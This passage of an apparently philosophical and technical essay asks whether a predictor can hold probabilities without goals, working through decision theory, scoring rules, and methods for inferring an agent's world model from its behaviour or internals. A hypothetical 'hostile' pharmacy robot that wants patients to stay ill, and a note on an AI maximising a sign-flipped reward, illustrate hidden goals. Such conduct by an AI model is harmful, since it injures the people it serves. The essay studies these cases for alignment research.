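*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, also by Dai, lists several interpretations of probability, including a more radical one in which all possible worlds are real and a world's probability measures how much a person cares about it. A world model without goals would then be a contradiction, since its probabilities would themselves be preferences.

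A commenter on *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, a post by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, prefers Jeffrey's theory to von Neumann and Morgenstern's because it requires only preferences that relate to the agent's current beliefs. On this view, the freedom to mix probability with value seems realistic. But this defence relies on the agent already having current beliefs, which a realist would welcome.

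David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, argues that a probability is nothing more than the bets a person would make. On this view, anticipating an event means betting time on thinking about it, and being surprised means losing such a bet. Matolcsi then uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle and finds that values affect the odds. In the puzzle, researchers toss a fair coin and wake a sleeper once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. A drug makes her forget each waking. Whenever she wakes, she chooses between two bets. One wins her a chocolate if the coin landed heads, and the other wins her a chocolate if a random number generator comes up below p. Her probability for heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent.

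If eating two chocolates and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, she is indifferent when ½ = ½·p + ½·2p, so p is 1/3. If the second, identical chocolate adds nothing, the condition is

½ = ½·p + ½·(1 − (1 − p)²),

and p is about 0.382. The coin and her information are the same in both cases. For everyday questions, Matolcsi avoids the problem by imagining a different prize, a happy planet that appears far away and that nothing on Earth affects. For questions such as whether we live in a simulation, Matolcsi gives up on probabilities and asks which action is at stake.

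The happy planet is another version of Savage's assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state, and choosing such a prize requires knowing the person's values. More generally, these arguments are about how to describe an agent's complete preferences, but the designer of a predictor starts with data, and the predictor may never have any preferences to describe.

### Beliefs as causes of preferences

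On the realist's account, the woman takes her umbrella because she thinks it may rain and hates getting wet. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* suggests that human credences are probably patterns of connections between nerve cells, which we identify by their normal role in relation to evidence and behaviour. A realist can therefore use a person's evidence to infer her credences when her bets don't settle them. If the umbrella seller has kept records for twenty years, and it rained on nine out of ten mornings like this one, then a credence of 0.9 in rain explains her bets better than one of 0.5. This inference assumes that she learns from her records, but it assumes nothing about what £10 is worth to her on a wet day.

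Meacham and Weisberg add that beliefs are connected to fear, anger, perception and memory as well as to preference. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. Given so many connections, Meacham and Weisberg find it implausible that preferences alone determine what someone believes.

Zynda shows that we can infer little about the form of a person's beliefs from her preferences. He imagines two men, Leonard and Maurice, with exactly the same preferences. Leonard's degrees of belief are probabilities, and he maximises expected utility. Maurice's degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, and where Leonard's is p, Maurice's is 9p + 1.

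With the numbers from the umbrella table, Leonard has 0.6 for dry weather and 0.4 for rain, while Maurice has 6.4 and 4.6. Maurice's numbers add up to 11, but his degree of belief in a certainty is 10, so they break the addition law even on his longer scale. He also uses a different decision rule, subtracting 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying it by a utility. Leaving the umbrella scores 5.4 × 10 + 3.6 × 0 = 54, and taking it scores 5.4 × 7 + 3.6 × 7 = 63. These are nine times Leonard's 6 and 7, so the two men always choose alike. A theorist who knows only their preferences can represent both men as having Leonard's probabilities, but it doesn't follow that Maurice has them. Meacham and Weisberg point out that one can likewise represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller.

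Meacham and Weisberg's own example separates belief from preference. A blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in peril, and he wants her in peril, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem would still assign him his old credences. A constructivist will object that such a mind is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the theorem.

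They argue that the assumption fails on every reading. As a claim about actual people, it conflicts with the evidence. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer, and experiments have found regular violations of Savage's axioms. If the claim is only that people come close to maximising expected utility, other theories predict their choices better. If the claim is about what people would believe if they obeyed the axioms, there is no evidence for it, because nobody has observed such people.

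One could instead define "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem assigns. The definition cannot be false, but most people would then have no degrees of belief, because their preferences violate the axioms. The advice to maximise expected utility would also become empty, since anyone it applied to would already be following it. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat credence as a theoretical notion drawn from everyday talk of confidence, and to leave it to psychology to explain what credence is.

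The evidence about shoppers doesn't apply to AI, because an engineer might build a machine whose choices satisfied the axioms exactly. The Holmes example still applies, because an engineer could alter the machine's stored forecasts and patch its decision rule so that every choice stayed the same. Anyone who defined the machine's beliefs by its choices would then have to say that its beliefs hadn't changed.

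### Which differences are only notation

Perhaps Leonard and Maurice have the same beliefs, represented on different scales. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that representing strength of belief from 0 to 1 is a convention, so believing something "to degree 7" need not be irrational.

Zynda considers the view that only the features shared by all the fitting representations are real. He argues that they share an order of likelihood, so it would be a fact that Leonard thinks rain is less likely than dry weather, but there would be no fact about how much less likely he thinks it is. Meacham and Weisberg object that an order is too little. People can decide immediately whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The sizes of the gaps in their confidence help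 explain why the first choice is faster. An order would also be too little for the woman with the umbrella, who needs to know whether the chance of rain is above 0.3.

Elliott's draft keeps the sizes and classifies views by which changes they treat as merely notational. The table shows what each change does to Leonard's 0.4 credence in rain, assuming the decision rule or the utilities change to keep his preferences the same.

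| Change to the credence p | New number for rain | Views that treat the change as notation |
|---|---|---|
| 10p | 4 | scalar realism, structural realism, constructivism |
| 9p + 1 | 4.6 | structural realism, constructivism |
| 10 to the power p | 2.51 | structural realism, constructivism |
| p², with an attitude to risk that cancels the squaring | 0.16 | constructivism |
| another probability, with state-dependent utilities | 0.9, for example | constructivism |

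A numerical realist rejects all five because they believe at most one set of numbers is correct. A scalar realist accepts the first because multiplying every credence by ten doesn't change any preferences, even if the decision rule stays the same.

Elliott defends structural realism by comparing credence with length. When we lay two planks end to end, we add their lengths in metres. If we recorded each length as 10 to the power of its value in metres, we would have to multiply instead, and rewrite every physical law that involves length. The planks and the laws' predictions would stay the same. We can likewise rewrite credences in a new format if we rewrite the decision rule to match.

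The new format must keep credence and utility independent, as in expected utility theory, where any credences can go with any utilities. So a notational variant needs one rule that translates each credence using only its number and another that does the same for each utility, and the translated pair must yield the same preferences. Maurice's format meets these conditions, since 9p + 1 depends only on p and his utilities are the same as Leonard's.

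The umbrella seller's rival descriptions fail the test. The first gives £10 a utility of 10 in both kinds of weather, while the second gives it 5.56 in rain and 50 on a dry day, and no rule can turn the number 10 into both 5.56 and 50. A structural realist therefore counts these as two different minds that make the same bets. The traveller's rival descriptions also fail, because the first assigns 0.25 to both the feast and the robbers, while the second assigns 0.125 to the feast and 0.375 to the robbers.

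This will not persuade a constructivist, who denies that credences and utilities are separate things in the agent. For a realist, though, their independence allows a world model without goals. Elliott's version of expected utility theory permits any utility function, including one that assigns every outcome the same utility. Such a function, combined with any set of credences, describes a system that has beliefs but is indifferent between outcomes.

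### A ranking of confidence

A realist still has to explain what settles a system's probabilities if its preferences don't. One candidate is the confidence ranking that Joyce adds to Jeffrey's theory, and a single comparison from it can settle the traveller's probabilities. If she is as confident of the feast as of the robbers, 0.25 × (1 + c) must equal 0.25 × (1 − c), so c is 0 and her original probabilities are correct.

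A ranking of events by confidence can be enough to fix a system's probabilities, even if the system has no preferences. Elliott's *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* points out that theorems like Savage's first use preferences to obtain such a ranking, and then derive unique probabilities from it. A system that already had the ranking would need only the second step. For example, if it is more confident of rain than of an event with probability 3/8, and less confident of rain than of one with probability 7/16, its probability for rain lies between those two values. Comparing rain with the outcomes of ten fair coin tosses would narrow the gap between the bounds to about a thousandth.

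The usual axioms for such a ranking come from Bruno de Finetti, and none of them mentions preferences:

- A certainty is more likely than an impossibility.
- Nothing is more likely than a certainty or less likely than an impossibility.
- Joining the same further proposition to each side of a comparison with "or" doesn't change which side is more likely, as long as it is incompatible with both sides.

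De Finetti's axioms for ranking events by likelihood do not quite guarantee that some probability function fits the ranking. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample with five states. A ranking that also includes the outcomes of enough coin tosses avoids the problem.

No aim or value is involved here, provided that being more confident is a state in its own right. If we explain "more confident of rain" as "would rather stake a prize on rain", we are again defining belief by preference, as Savage did. The philosopher David Christensen, whose argument Meacham and Weisberg discuss, keeps confidence and preference separate by treating the link between them as a norm. On his view, a person who is more confident of rain ought to prefer the bet on rain, but she may fail to.

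### Probability as an extension of logic

The physicists Richard Cox, in 1946, and Edwin Jaynes, in later work, started from requirements for consistent reasoning. Jaynes described the reasoner as a robot that gives each proposition a number for its plausibility given the evidence. The plausibility of "A and B" must depend only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A, and the plausibility of "not A" must depend only on the plausibility of A. Different ways of working out the same answer must agree.

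A robot can work out the plausibility of "wind, rain and thunder" by joining wind with rain first, or rain with thunder first. Both orders must give the same result, so the rule F for joining plausibilities must satisfy F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)). Under some smoothness assumptions, rescaling the numbers turns every such rule into multiplication, and a further rescaling makes the plausibilities of A and "not A" add to 1. The rescaled numbers then obey the laws of probability. A structural realist would regard the rescaling as a change of notation.

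The argument doesn't refer to goals, but it assumes that a single number can represent any state of uncertainty. People who think opinions can be vague or incomparable reject that assumption. The argument also needs a rich set of propositions, and in 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern published a counterexample with finitely many states.

Cox's requirements also don't determine the initial probabilities. Jaynes added that the robot should give equal plausibility to possibilities it has the same knowledge about, but the result can then depend on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who divides tomorrow's weather into wet and dry may give rain a probability of 1/2, while someone who divides it into dry, drizzle and downpour may give it 2/3.

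### Accuracy

Joyce's 1998 argument starts from the idea that credences should be close to the truth. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather. We can measure her inaccuracy by adding the squared distances of her credences from the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. Whatever the weather, her inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have given 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so she can tell in advance that they are sure to be more accurate. Joyce proved that, for a suitable class of measures, some alternative is sure to be more accurate exactly when a person's credences break the laws of probability.

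The argument depends on how we measure error. Suppose there are three possible kinds of weather, and a forecaster's penalty is the sum of the distances between the forecast probabilities and the truth, rather than the sum of the squared distances. A forecaster who gives each kind a probability of 1/3 gets a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whatever happens. One who gives each kind 0 gets a penalty of only 1, even though one of the three must occur. Joyce has to exclude this measure, and his reasons are claims about which errors are worse.

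Even acceptable measures can rank two forecasters differently. Suppose it rained on both days of a weekend. One forecaster gave rain a probability of 0.25 each day, and another gave it 0.99 on Saturday and 0.01 on Sunday. If we penalize each forecast by the square of its distance from 1, the totals are 1.125 for the first forecaster and 0.98 for the second, so the second did better. If the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of each forecast, the totals are 2.77 and 4.62, so the first did better, because the logarithm penalizes near-certainty about something false much more heavily.

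So a value is still involved, but it need not belong to the system. A manufacturer can test thermometers for accuracy, and decide which errors matter most, without building a thermometer that wants to be accurate. Joyce's argument also leaves open which probabilities a forecaster should have. Credences of 0.01 and 0.4 in rain can both obey the laws of probability, so the forecaster still needs evidence and a prior to choose between them.

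Some philosophers later evaluated credences by their expected accuracy, treating the adoption of a credence as an act and accuracy as its utility. This approach requires a justification for calculating expected values. If that justification came from a representation theorem, belief would again depend on preference. To avoid this, Easwaran reverses the usual order. He takes credences and the values of outcomes as given, and derives the preferences an agent ought to have.

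He starts with dominance, the rule that one act is better than another if it gives a better outcome in every state. He then adds rules about when an agent should be indifferent. Under one of these, which allows trade-offs, the agent should be indifferent to a change that makes an act's outcome worse by some amount in one set of states and better by the same amount in an equally probable set.

The umbrella table shows how this works. Leaving the umbrella has a utility of 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. We can divide the states into five equally probable parts, three dry and two wet, with utilities of 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0. Moving 4 from the first part to the fourth and 4 from the second to the fifth leaves 6, 6, 10, 4 and 4. Moving 2 from the third part to each of the last two then leaves 6 in every part. Each step is a matter of indifference. Taking the umbrella gives 7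 in every part, so by dominance she ought to take it.

This derivation assumes numerical probabilities and utilities. Easwaran shows that decision theory can work in this direction and give the same verdicts in ordinary cases, though he does not claim to have refuted the usual view. If credence comes first, a system can have credences before it has values, or without ever having values.

### A system with no preferences

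The theorems of Savage and Jeffrey apply to an agent only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. A system that ranks nothing violates the axiom of completeness. One that ranks everything equally violates Savage's P5, and in Jeffrey's theory its preferences fit any probabilities. Neither theorem can therefore show that such a system has beliefs. Nor can either show that it lacks them, unless we assume constructivism, the view that there is nothing to belief beyond preference.

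A realist also faces a difficulty, because human credences both respond to evidence and guide choices, while the states of a predictor without preferences only respond to evidence. A person who loses interest in everything for an afternoon still knows what day it is, but her beliefs guided her choices that morning and will again, whereas the states of a predictor built without goals have never guided any choices.

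The predictor's numbers can still guide the people who use it, as when someone takes an umbrella because it gives a 0.4 probability of rain. The predictor has beliefs if belief requires only a state that responds properly to evidence and could guide somebody's choices, but not if the state must guide the system's own choices. An engineer can do without the word "belief", as long as something other than preference determines which of the system's numbers are its probabilities.

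## What a system's behaviour reveals about its world model

Even if a system has definite probabilities and goals, someone who sees only its behaviour may be unable to tell which probabilities and goals it has. Suppose a pharmacy robot chooses between a red pill that cures 80 per cent of patients and a blue pill that cures 30 per cent, and always hands out the blue one. It may want to cure people but have the two pills mixed up, or it may know the cure rates and want people to stay ill.

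| | Mistaken robot | Hostile robot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that red cures | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Probability that blue cures | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Utility of a cure | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of no cure | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility of red | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected utility of blue | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Both robots prefer blue by 0.5. If we charged the robot for blue pills, both would switch to red at the same price.

Showing the robot the real cure rates might help us tell whether it is mistaken or hostile, because a mistaken robot that learned from them would switch to red. But a robot that kept handing out blue could be either hostile or a mistaken robot that ignores evidence. To interpret the result, we need an assumption about how the robot learns.

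### Goals and planners

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner covers everything between the goal and the action, including skill, bias and false belief. A pair fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the environment and everything the agent would do in it.

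Any reward function fits any observed behaviour π, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. Watching the agent in more environments removes some other ambiguities about rewards, but it need not remove this one. Whatever an AI did to help such an agent, there would be some reward function for which its loss was at least half the largest possible loss.

A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair. They find three explanations that are nearly as short as any explanation can be:

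- The agent has a reward of 0 for everything, and its planner produces π regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so it can't be much shorter than a program for π. Each of the three explanations adds only a few lines to that program, and each is as uninformative as the utility function that rewards a program for printing 0.4.

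Simplicity doesn't settle the direction of the goal either. If an agent that maximises R fits the behaviour, so does an agent that minimises −R, and the two descriptions have almost the same length. On Elliott's structural realism, one could regard the reversed signs as a change of notation, since the decision rule changes to match. The reversal becomes dangerous when an AI separates −R from the minimising decision rule and maximises it.

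Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the three above. It would have to include, for example, how much the last digits of a person's social security number affect what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so picking one explanation adds information that isn't in the behaviour. The whole comparison assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short.

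They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's goals, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

### Holding the beliefs or the goals fixed

Most practical methods assume something about beliefs to infer goals. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that do this, one in economics and one in machine learning. The standard calculation in economics uses the same probabilities for what happens after an action and what the person expects to happen, so it assumes her beliefs are correct. In machine learning, the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. If such a method assumes that drivers know the roads, it will treat a driver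 who wrongly thinks a road is closed as someone who dislikes that road.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts from a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together. The formula needs prior probabilities for both, and a model of how an agent with a given goal and belief would act. The paper then assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, which leaves only the goal and the state of the environment to infer.

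Other researchers give people tasks with known rewards and infer what the participants believe about how the tasks work, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes. Similarly, if we knew that the pharmacy robot wanted to cure patients, we could conclude that it had confused the pills.

Even if we know an agent's goal, seeing it in only one environment is not enough to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that wants patients to recover and chooses between two treatments, A and B. It knows exactly how often each works. Doctors now plan to give every patient a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a set level, and we want to know which treatment the AI will choose.

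Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that the AI might have. In both, A helps two patients in five and B helps three in five, and the models also agree when we separate patients by blood pressure. But they differ on what happens once everyone takes the second drug. In one model, A then helps one patient in five and B helps four. In the other, A helps four in five and B helps two. We cannot tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has, or which treatment it will choose.

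The behaviour does rule out some possibilities. With the second drug, the AI's estimate of B's success rate minus A's must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. If we are also unsure of the AI's goal, and know only that at least 90 per cent of recoveries count as successes by its own standard, the range for this difference, measured by that standard, widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If we know nothing about how its standard relates to recovery, the range is −1 to 1, and we can infer nothing.

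### Finding where an agent changes its mind

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that knowing an agent's goal can be enough to infer its world model if we also see how the agent responds when its environment changes. Suppose a household robot decides whether to pack its owner's umbrella. We know it uses the utilities from the umbrella table, which are 10 for leaving the umbrella on a dry day, 0 for leaving it on a wet day, and 7 for taking it. We also have a machine that can control the wind or the rain, and we always tell the robot what the machine will do.

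To find r, the robot's probability of rain if the machine makes the wind blow from the east, we can proceed as follows:

1. We set the wind to east and leave the rain to its usual causes. The robot leaves the umbrella, so r is at most 0.3.
2. We look for an intervention that changes its choice. If we make rain certain, it takes the umbrella.
3. We mix the two interventions. The machine sets an east wind with probability α, and otherwise makes rain certain. As α falls from 1 to 0, the robot switches from leaving the umbrella to taking it.
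4. We write down an equation for the switch point, where the two options are equally good.

With an east wind, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility 10(1 − r) − 7 = 3 − 10r higher than taking it. With certain rain, the difference is −7. At the switch point, therefore,

α(3 − 10r) − 7(1 − α) = 0, which gives r = 1 − 0.7/α.

If the robot switches at α = 0.875, r is 0.2.

We can do the same for a west wind. Suppose the robot then takes the umbrella. We mix the west wind with certain dry weather, and the robot switches at α = 0.5, which gives a probability of rain of 0.6. Since changing the wind changes the probability of rain, the wind must be a cause of rain in the recovered model. Finally, we mix certain dry weather with the case where we set neither the wind nor the rain. If the robot switches at α = 0.75, its overall probability of rain is 0.4. If the wind can only be east or west,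 the robot's probability for a west wind must be 0.5, because 0.4 is halfway between 0.2 and 0.6.

Richens and Everitt's proof works backwards from the utility to its causes, and then to their causes. It recovers both the causal graph and the probabilities that go with it.

The calculation depends on the utilities. Someone who thought the robot rated a wet walk at 5 instead of 0 would get r = 0.54 from the same switch point of 0.875. He could discover his mistake by mixing certain rain with certain dry weather, since the robot would start taking the umbrella at a 0.3 chance of rain instead of the 0.6 he expected. But this check is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method again, and it works only if the robot believes the chances we announce and chooses the option it rates highest. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't assume either.

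The theorem has several conditions besides a known utility:

- The agent must respond well to every such intervention and mixture, including interventions on variables it can't observe.
- Its decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility, apart from the decision itself. Packing an umbrella meets this condition because it doesn't change the weather. Richens and Everitt expect that the result would hold without it.
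- No single choice can be best in every possible environment.
- The theorem covers "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the outcomes vary but not their average.

If the agent always chooses optimally, the recovered model is exact. If its expected utility can fall short of the best possible by up to δ, the recovered probabilities contain errors, and the bound on those errors grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may also miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt measured how the errors depend on δ by running the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

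They also prove a converse, that anyone who has an accurate causal model can use it to find good choices for other goals that concern the same variables. This supports the idea that a world model can be separated from the goal of the agent that learned it. But the goal still affects what the recovered model covers, because the method finds only the variables that influence the agent's utility. The umbrella robot's choices, for example, would reveal nothing about its beliefs about train times.

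### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment the same and vary the goal. Their agent receives its goal as an input, so the observer always knows what the goal is. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

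Goals that offer a choice can reveal the agent's probabilities. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp with unknown probability P. We tell the agent to pull the lever 100 times and to commit in advance to making the lamp light either at most k times or more than k times. If it always commits to the more likely option, it will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches when k is about 30, P is about 0.3.

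Richens and colleagues prove that their algorithm can recover every such probability, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent has half the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.14 for goals with 51 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals with 201. For any fixed failure rate δ below 1, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of sub-goals, even if the agent usually fails. When δ is very small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

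The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. If P is 0.001, an agent with half the best possible success rate on goals with 101 sub-goals could be wrong by up to 0.006, so it might treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible. An agent that pursues only immediate goals may need no model at all, since Richens and colleagues prove that we can't bound the probabilities from the behaviour of such an agent, even a perfect one.

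They also tested a simplified algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments.

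Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method for inferring rewards, derives the goal from behaviour and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive the world model from behaviour and a goal. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, we cannot infer both the goal and the world model from behaviour alone.

Both theorems let us recover how the environment actually works, because an agent that does well must have an accurate model of it. Richens and colleagues can also recover an agent's own model, which may be wrong, if they assume that it pursues the given goals well according to that model. Under this assumption, if a pharmacy robot gave out blue pills when told to cure patients and red pills when told to keep them ill, we would conclude that it was obedient but had mixed up the pills. But a robot with true beliefs that did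 the opposite of whatever we asked would behave identically. Success at many goals is therefore good evidence of true beliefs, but failure may come from false beliefs or from a goal we didn't choose.

### Goals written as probabilities

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, makes the distinction harder to see because it represents goals as probabilities too. On Levine's account, an active-inference agent has a world model, which gives the probabilities of its future observations under each policy. It also has a goal distribution g, which assigns higher probabilities to the observations it prefers. For example, a creature whose g puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C will find being cold "surprising", so it will put on a coat.

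We can translate g into an ordinary utility function by adding up its logarithms over the observations x₁, x₂ and so on:

u = Σ log g(xₜ).

Suppose a heating system has g = 0.9 for a warm room and g = 0.1 for a cold one. Its world model gives a warm room a probability of 0.8 with the heater on and 0.3 with it off. If utility is the natural logarithm of g, the expected utility is 0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.54 with the heater on and −1.64 with it off, so the system turns the heater on.

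The goal distribution g and the system's predictions both give a probability that the room is warm. If the room keeps turning out colder than expected, the system should lower its predictions but leave g at 0.9 and try to warm the room. If it used its predictions as its goal, it would look for the most predictable surroundings, such as a dark, quiet room.

Writing goals this way does not help someone who can only observe behaviour. The mistaken pharmacy robot could have a g of 0.9 for a cure and the hostile one a g of 0.1, yet both would make the same choices. Even if we knew a robot's predictions, its choices might not settle the exact value of g. Doubling all its utilities would leave its preferences between observations unchanged, but would raise a g of 0.9 for a cure to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

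A designer who tried to remove the goal by making g flat would remove the system's preference for some observations over others, but the system would still prefer actions that it expected to be informative. This is because active inference also scores a policy by how much the agent expects its observations to reveal about hidden states. To remove the preference for information as well, the designer would have to drop that term from the score or leave the system with no choice of actions.

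### Looking inside the network

An engineer can examine an AI system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. She can therefore rule out some of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations, for example by checking whether the pharmacy robot is only following a stored list of actions. She would still have to work out which internal numbers represent probabilities and which represent values.

The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to read some feature of the world from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. In a well-known example from 2022, described by Richens and Everitt, researchers studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in its activations. When they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed as if the pieces had moved, even for boards unlike any in its training.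 This is good evidence that a predictor can represent the state of a game without being trained to win, but it doesn't show how to separate beliefs from goals in a system that has both.

Richens and colleagues point to more recent evidence, from 2023 and 2025, that agents trained without an explicit world model may plan ahead. But they identify several weaknesses in probing:

- Researchers train the probe, so it may be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe, or in the combination of the two.
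- A probe may need retraining if the network or its environment changes.
- Many probes find a representation of the current state, such as the positions of the pieces, but not of how actions change it.
- Testing a representation by altering it assumes that the agent will adapt sensibly to the change, which comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model already.

Probing has one advantage over inferring a world model from behaviour. An agent may know a lot about its environment but plan badly, and a probe could find knowledge that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

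In the mistaken robot, the engineer might find 0.8 stored for blue, and in the hostile one 0.7. A probe trained to find the robot's favourite pill would work on both. To separate beliefs from goals, she could change the evidence and the instructions independently. If she showed the robot new trial results, its probability of a cure should change. If she only told it to pursue a different goal, that probability should stay the same while its expected utilities changed.

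This test works only if the network represents the two separately. A robot trained on a single goal might compute the expected utility of each pill directly and never represent the cure rate on its own. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it leaves open whether the agent represents the recovered model anywhere internally, as Levine points out.

The engineer of a system that only makes predictions has an advantage, because she chose what to train it on. Richens and Everitt treat ordinary prediction as a decision problem in which the forecast is the decision and the utility is minus the loss, the penalty for a bad forecast. If training has worked well, the engineer can use the loss to interpret the forecasts. For example, the rain classifier's output of 0.57 meant a probability of 0.4 because its designer had given rain double weight.

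## How the loss and the prior shape what a predictor reports

The engineer of a predictor chooses its loss, its training data and its prior, even if she chooses the prior only by picking a type of network and an initialization. All three affect how the predictor's outputs relate to the evidence. The simplest cases are forecasts that don't affect what they forecast, such as a forecast of tomorrow's rain.

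### Why the true probability gets the best grade

A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on a forecast and an outcome. It is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their actual probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) say that Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that dishonest forecasters could not exploit, in 1950. John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

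Brier's rule is the squared loss. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of p and reports q. Her penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry, so she expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from her uncertainty about the weather. The other term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so reporting p is best.

The log loss, which most classifiers and language models use in training, is −ln q if it rains and −ln(1 − q) if it stays dry. The expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope as q increases is

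−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The slope is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above it. The minimum is again at q = p.

The absolute difference between the forecast and the truth, which Joyce had to exclude as a measure of error, lacks this property. Under that penalty, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.4 and reports q expects a penalty of 0.4(1 − q) + 0.6q = 0.4 + 0.2q, so she does best by reporting 0. Meteorologists call a gap between a forecaster's judgment and her published forecast "hedging". *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) explains that proper rules discourage hedging because no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual judgment.

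A network has no judgment to report at the start of training. Training adjusts it to lower its average loss over an archive. If it rained on 40 per cent of the archive's days with a certain pattern of wind and pressure, an output of 0.4 gives the lowest average loss on those days. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result that a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when only the true conditional probabilities minimise the expected penalty. This argument depends only on where the minimum lies, so we don't have to suppose that the network wants a good score.

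### Double weight on rain

The classifier that Fornasiere and colleagues credit with a preference has double weight on one class. If that class is rain, its expected log loss is −2p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). At the minimum,

2p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which gives q = 2p/(1 + p).

A probability of 0.3 therefore comes out as 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) proves that the same formula holds for every smooth, strictly proper loss with two classes, including squared loss. The table shows how far the best output moves under two weights.

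| True probability of rain | Equal weights | Rain weighted 2 to 1 | Rain weighted 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.917 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.977 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.993 |

An output of 0.46 is as ambiguous on its own as the classifier's 0.57 was. It could also come from a probability of 0.63 with dry weather counted double. Like the umbrella seller's bets, the output depends only on the products of probability and weight, here 0.3 × 2 for rain and 0.7 × 1 for dry weather, so the weighting is state-dependent utility in another form.

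*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers sometimes resample the training data instead of weighting the loss. Training with equal weights on an archive that contains every wet day twice also leads to an output of 0.46, as does a prior that doubles the odds of rain. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the doubled weight as a preference, but a forecaster who thought the archive had missed half the wet days would also report 0.46. Whether the 0.46 reflects a preference depends on why somebody chose the weight.

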